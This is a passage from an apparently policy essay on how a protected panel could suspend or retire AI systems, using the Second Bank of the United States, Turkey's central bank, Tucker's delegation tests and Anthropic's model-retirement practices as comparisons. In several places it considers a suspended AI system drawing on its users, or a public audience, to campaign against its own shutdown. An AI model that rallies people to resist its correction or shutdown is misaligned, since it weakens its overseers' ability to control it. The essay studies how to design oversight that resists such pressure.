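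Biddle retaliated by calling in loans, which caused a minor panic. Between December 1833 and June 1834, people sent Congress more than 700 petitions about the deposits, 70% of them in favor of returning the money. The Senate censured Jackson, but Congress did not make him return the deposits. Biddle's tactic angered businesses and seemed to confirm Jackson's claim that one institution had too much power. TikTok's call-in campaign later strengthened the case against the app in much the same way.

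Historians disagree about which side was right. Financial History (2016) reports that Arthur Schlesinger portrayed Jackson's side in 1945 as defending ordinary people against a rich elite, while Bray Hammond portrayed them in 1957 as greedy upstarts. Green, in *Economic perspective on the political history of the Second Bank*, reports a consensus that the opposition came from people who objected to expanding federal power and from state banks whose profits the Bank held down. He tentatively suggests that debtors who wanted easier credit also played a large part. Perkins (2012) blames the Bank's supporters for refusing modest compromises. Morrison (2015), in *This Means (Bank) War!*, argues that the two sides very nearly avoided the conflict.

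The Supreme Court majority attributes the financial panics between 1837 and 1907 "in no small part" to Jackson's campaign against the national bank. But it made this claim while defending the Federal Reserve's independence, and many other causes could have contributed over those seventy years. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in his dissent that closing an early national bank was different from abolishing a modern central bank, because the early banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks.

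What the public wanted is also hard to determine. Jackson's victory suggests that many voters shared his view of the Bank, although they were voting on other issues too. Most petitions supported the Bank, but people who needed credit had more reason to sign one. Supporters and opponents of an AI shutdown could find similar evidence that the public was on their side.

### Turkey's central bank

In July 2018, shortly before President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took the oath for a new term, his government abolished the central bank governor's five-year term. It also dropped the ten-year experience requirement for deputy governors, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor* (2018). Central Banking's *Erdoğan tightens grip on central bank with sweeping decree* reports that he also took over several powers that had belonged to the prime minister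 or the cabinet. He could now appoint governors himself, for four-year terms (Hürriyet Daily News' *President to appoint central bank governor for 4 year period*).

A year later Erdoğan dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who still had a year to serve (Quartz). He was dismissed because he had not cut interest rates quickly enough, according to Daily Sabah (2021). The order cited the new decrees, though critics said the law did not allow the president to dismiss a governor (Bianet). Erdoğan had dismissed two more governors by March 2021. Turkey's constitutional court struck down parts of the 2018 decree in June 2024, too late to help any of the three. A presidential adviser said Erdoğan could dismiss governors even after the ruling, according to Central Banking's *Turkish court challenges president over governor dismissals*.

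*Exchange Rate and Inflation under Weak Monetary Policy* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, 2022) links the turnover to the government's demand for low rates. In autumn 2021 the bank cut its rate by five percentage points while inflation was four times its target. Between 2003 and September 2021, the price of a dollar rose by about 420% in lira and about 30% in other emerging-market currencies. Government debt was low for most of this period, so the state's finances do not explain the policy.

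However, Turkey began to diverge from other emerging markets around 2011, seven years before the decrees. Demiralp and Demiralp (2019) found in *Erosion of Central Bank independence in Turkey* that the bank had been giving in to pressure while the law still guaranteed its freedom to set policy. The decrees made an existing problem worse. A shutdown panel could likewise lose its independence in practice long before anyone changed its rules, so outsiders should watch its decisions as well as its rules.

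### Making an override harder

A body's protection depends partly on what happens if nobody acts. The Second Bank needed a new law to survive, so anyone who could block a law could close it. Congress had a majority for renewal but not the two-thirds needed to override Jackson's veto. In 1927 Congress extended the Federal Reserve's charter indefinitely, so the Fed's opponents now have to pass a law to abolish it. A shutdown order that expires unless somebody renews it would have the same weakness as the Second Bank, because anyone who could block the renewal could end the order.

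A supermajority rule makes it harder to override a shutdown decision. If all 435 members of the US House vote, a two-thirds rule raises the number of votes needed from 218 to 290. It also allows 146 members to keep a mistaken shutdown in force. A legislature can usually repeal such a rule by an ordinary majority, unless the rule is in the constitution.

Another protection is to require several bodies to agree before a shutdown can be overridden. Suppose three must agree, and each has a 30% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all three agree is 2.7%. If a campaign raises each body's chance to 60%, the combined chance rises to 21.6%, compared with 60% if only one body decided. In practice the same campaign would reach all three, so their decisions would not be independent and the protection would be weaker. The requirement also makes a mistaken shutdown harder to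 reverse. If each body had an 80% chance of recognising the mistake, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

A law could give anger time to fade by delaying changes to a panel's powers. For example, changes could take effect after six months and not apply to cases already open. Campaigners would then have to keep up support for longer, and in the persuasion experiments more than half the effect of a conversation disappeared within a month. But a clinic that needs the system would also have to wait.

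The best way to limit these drawbacks is probably to make the panel hard to change but let it reverse its own decisions quickly. It could then end a suspension within days of receiving new evidence, without a vote in the legislature. This works only if the panel is willing to admit a mistake, so someone outside it should be able to demand a review.

### The democratic objection

In his veto message, Jackson attacked the concentration of power "in the hands of a few men irresponsible to the people". The same complaint applies to a protected shutdown panel. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that "we cannot vote out our unelected governors" and that judges can't make up for this. A court can check whether a panel followed the law, but it can't give people a say in what the panel should value.

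People who have organised their work, medical care or daily life around an AI system would lose something important if the panel shut it down, although they have done nothing wrong. They may also know more than the panel's members about what the system does well.

They still have this claim even if the system influenced their opinions. Voters also get their opinions from newspapers, churches, employers and advertisers, and democracies count their votes anyway. If officials could dismiss an opinion because of its origin, they could dismiss almost any criticism of themselves. Justice Thomas's dissent in the Cook case shows how easily support for expert government can turn into contempt for voters. He quotes Woodrow Wilson, the president who signed the Federal Reserve Act, calling the people "selfish, ignorant, timid, stubborn" and "foolish".

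Some people also think that an AI system may have interests that matter morally, and Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its own models. If an AI system does have such interests, shutting it down affects a party that has no vote, and the users who speak up for it may be the ones the panel has been told to discount. Experts in cybersecurity or weapons have no special authority to settle whether AI systems have such interests.

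An unaccountable panel may also be wrong or unintentionally help a rival. State banks that disliked the Second Bank's discipline gained when it closed, and some received the government's deposits. A shutdown today would send customers to other AI developers, which may employ or fund many of the experts qualified to sit on a panel.

These are good reasons to give users a hearing and a reasoned answer, and to let elected officials change the panel's powers, but they are weaker reasons to let the largest campaign decide an individual case. Few of the people a dangerous system might harm will write letters, though they deserve equal consideration.

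### Tucker's tests for delegation

Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, argues that too much government power lies in unelected hands. He would give an independent agency power only after wide public debate, and only if the arrangement passes seven tests. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the tests and explains that he does not consider expertise a sufficient reason to delegate, because experts can advise elected officials, who then decide. Tucker is therefore more demanding than Maskin and Tirole, whose model favours unaccountable officials for technical decisions.

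The tests apply to shutdown decisions as follows:

1. *The goal can be specified.* "Prevent serious harm" is too vague for anyone to judge whether a panel has succeeded. "Suspend any model that fails these published tests until it passes" is clear enough. The Fed has a similar problem with its duty to keep the financial system stable, and Tucker suggests stating how often society will tolerate a major crisis. A legislature could set a comparable limit for AI, though nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to enforce it precisely.

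2. *Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost.* Most people will probably go on opposing AI systems that help attackers build weapons. Their views on emotional dependence or the moral status of AI could change a great deal within a few years. A panel could handle the first subject more safely than the others.

3. *Politicians have trouble committing to a policy.* Shutdown decisions pass this test most clearly, because hospitals that doubt a threatened suspension won't keep the backups that would make it bearable.

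4. *The tools work, and there are experts outside the agency.* A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. An order can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or stolen. Outside experts exist, but many work for developers, and the others often lack the access they would need to check a panel's conclusions.

5. *The agency won't make big choices about who gains and loses, about values or about political power.* A short suspension for a specific technical fault might pass. Permanent retirement of a widely used system probably fails, because somebody has to weigh disabled users' needs against other people's safety and decide how much a model's possible interests count.

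6. *The legislature can supervise both the agency and the policy.* Legislators would need access to confidential test results, because published summaries may leave out the most important evidence. They would also need to know who made each decision, which was unclear to members of Congress during Fable 5's suspension.

7. *Public esteem can keep officials committed to the goal.* A central banker can become famous for beating inflation. A panel member who prevents a disaster can expect much less public credit, so this test is hard to pass.

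A panel with a narrow power to suspend systems temporarily could pass most of these tests if developers gave outsiders enough access, but one that could permanently retire any system it considered harmful would fail at least the first and fifth. Tucker treats the seven tests as necessary conditions, so a strong case on commitment can't make up for a failure on values.

Tucker also sets out rules for designing an agency. Members should have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to appoint a committee of allies. Any power politicians have to override the agency should be explicit in law, and they should have to explain any override to the legislature and the public, which would rule out quietly refusing to enforce a decision. He also says an agency should not be able to impose ruinous fines. By the same reasoning, it should not be able to close a company's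 only product permanently without a further decision by someone more accountable.

He considers legal job security essential, but in the United States the president can now fire the heads of most agencies that give orders to companies.

### Suspending first and deciding later

Tucker's tests support a compromise that separates an urgent suspension from a permanent retirement. A protected panel suspends the system but requires the developer to keep the weights. The panel publishes its reasons at once, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Anyone may then object, and the panel publicly records each objection, who sent it and any financial interest they have. A different group reviews the evidence and the objections by a fixed date, and can restore the system, allow it for some uses or extend the suspension. Elected officials or an accountable board decide whether to retire it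 permanently.

A public record would help the reviewers judge objections by their evidence rather than by how many people send them. If 9,000 people send the same argument, the reviewers need to answer it only once, but they should do so properly. If someone reports a specific hardship, staff can check it and arrange an exception or a replacement. The record would also expose private approaches from rival developers who want the suspension to continue.

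Developers normally keep the weights of retired models. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that retirement almost never means deleting a model completely. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models and of those it uses heavily inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this as more than he had seen from other developers, but wanted a practical way for people to keep using old models.

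In its retirement interviews, Anthropic records each model's preferences about future models and keeps the transcripts with the weights. It has not promised to act on a model's requests. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. The model asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model, and Anthropic did both.

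Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3. Paying users can still talk to the retired model, and developers can request access. In its interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement but wanted to keep sharing its thoughts, so the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them, and they have set a high bar for rejecting one.

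These measures partly address the concerns of people who think models have interests. A model can record its views without recruiting users to speak for it, and if its weights are preserved, it could be brought back later. But an interview is weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company.

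Anthropic designed the process for routine retirements, and parts of it would be risky if a model were suspended for safety reasons. A newsletter by the model would give it a public audience while reviewers were deciding its future. Reviewers could instead read its interview, and outsiders could see the transcript after the decision. Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 partly because many users and staff loved it, which is reasonable for a harmless old model, but popularity would be a poor reason to restore a suspended one.

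The promise to keep the weights is also voluntary and lasts only as long as the company does. A law based on this compromise would need to specify who looks after the weights if a developer closes and how to protect them from theft, since thieves who copied a suspended model could run it without safeguards.

### A review gives campaigners time

The main weakness of this compromise is that campaigners know a decision under review can still change, and when it might. The Second Bank's supporters had almost four years between the veto and the end of the charter, and sent hundreds of petitions in seven months of that time. They failed, but Jackson was unusually stubborn and had just won an election. Fable 5's supporters got the model back in nineteen days, though technical changes probably helped.

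In the earlier invented example, a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, leaving a dangerous one running causes a loss of 100, and shutting down a safe one causes a loss of 5. Suppose a review takes ten weeks, about a tenth of a model's two-year working life, and that the harms and benefits are spread evenly over that life. Suspending the system during the review avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and causes one of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it is better than leaving the system on by 0.55.

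Suppose the suspension provokes a campaign that lowers the chance of the review ending in a permanent shutdown, by the same number of percentage points for dangerous and safe systems. Each point of that reduction adds about 0.05 to the expected loss, so a reduction of 11 points cancels the benefit of suspending first. A campaign could plausibly have an effect that large. However, leaving the system on would let it talk to users throughout the review, which could also produce a campaign.

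A shorter review would give campaigners less time, but also give the developer less time to fix the fault and users less time to send useful evidence. If the panel published its restoration criteria on the first day, campaigners would at least know which facts could change the result. Helping users move straight away to a safer system would leave fewer of them desperate by the time of the review.

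The law must also say what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. If the system comes back automatically, its supporters can get it restored by delaying the review, perhaps by filing more objections than the reviewers can handle. If it stays off, the panel can turn a temporary suspension into a permanent one without justifying it. One answer is to keep the system off for one short extension and pass the case to a second group of reviewers. If they also fail to decide, the legislature or board responsible for permanent retirements would have to vote in public, but that vote would be open to the same pressure the panel was meant to resist.
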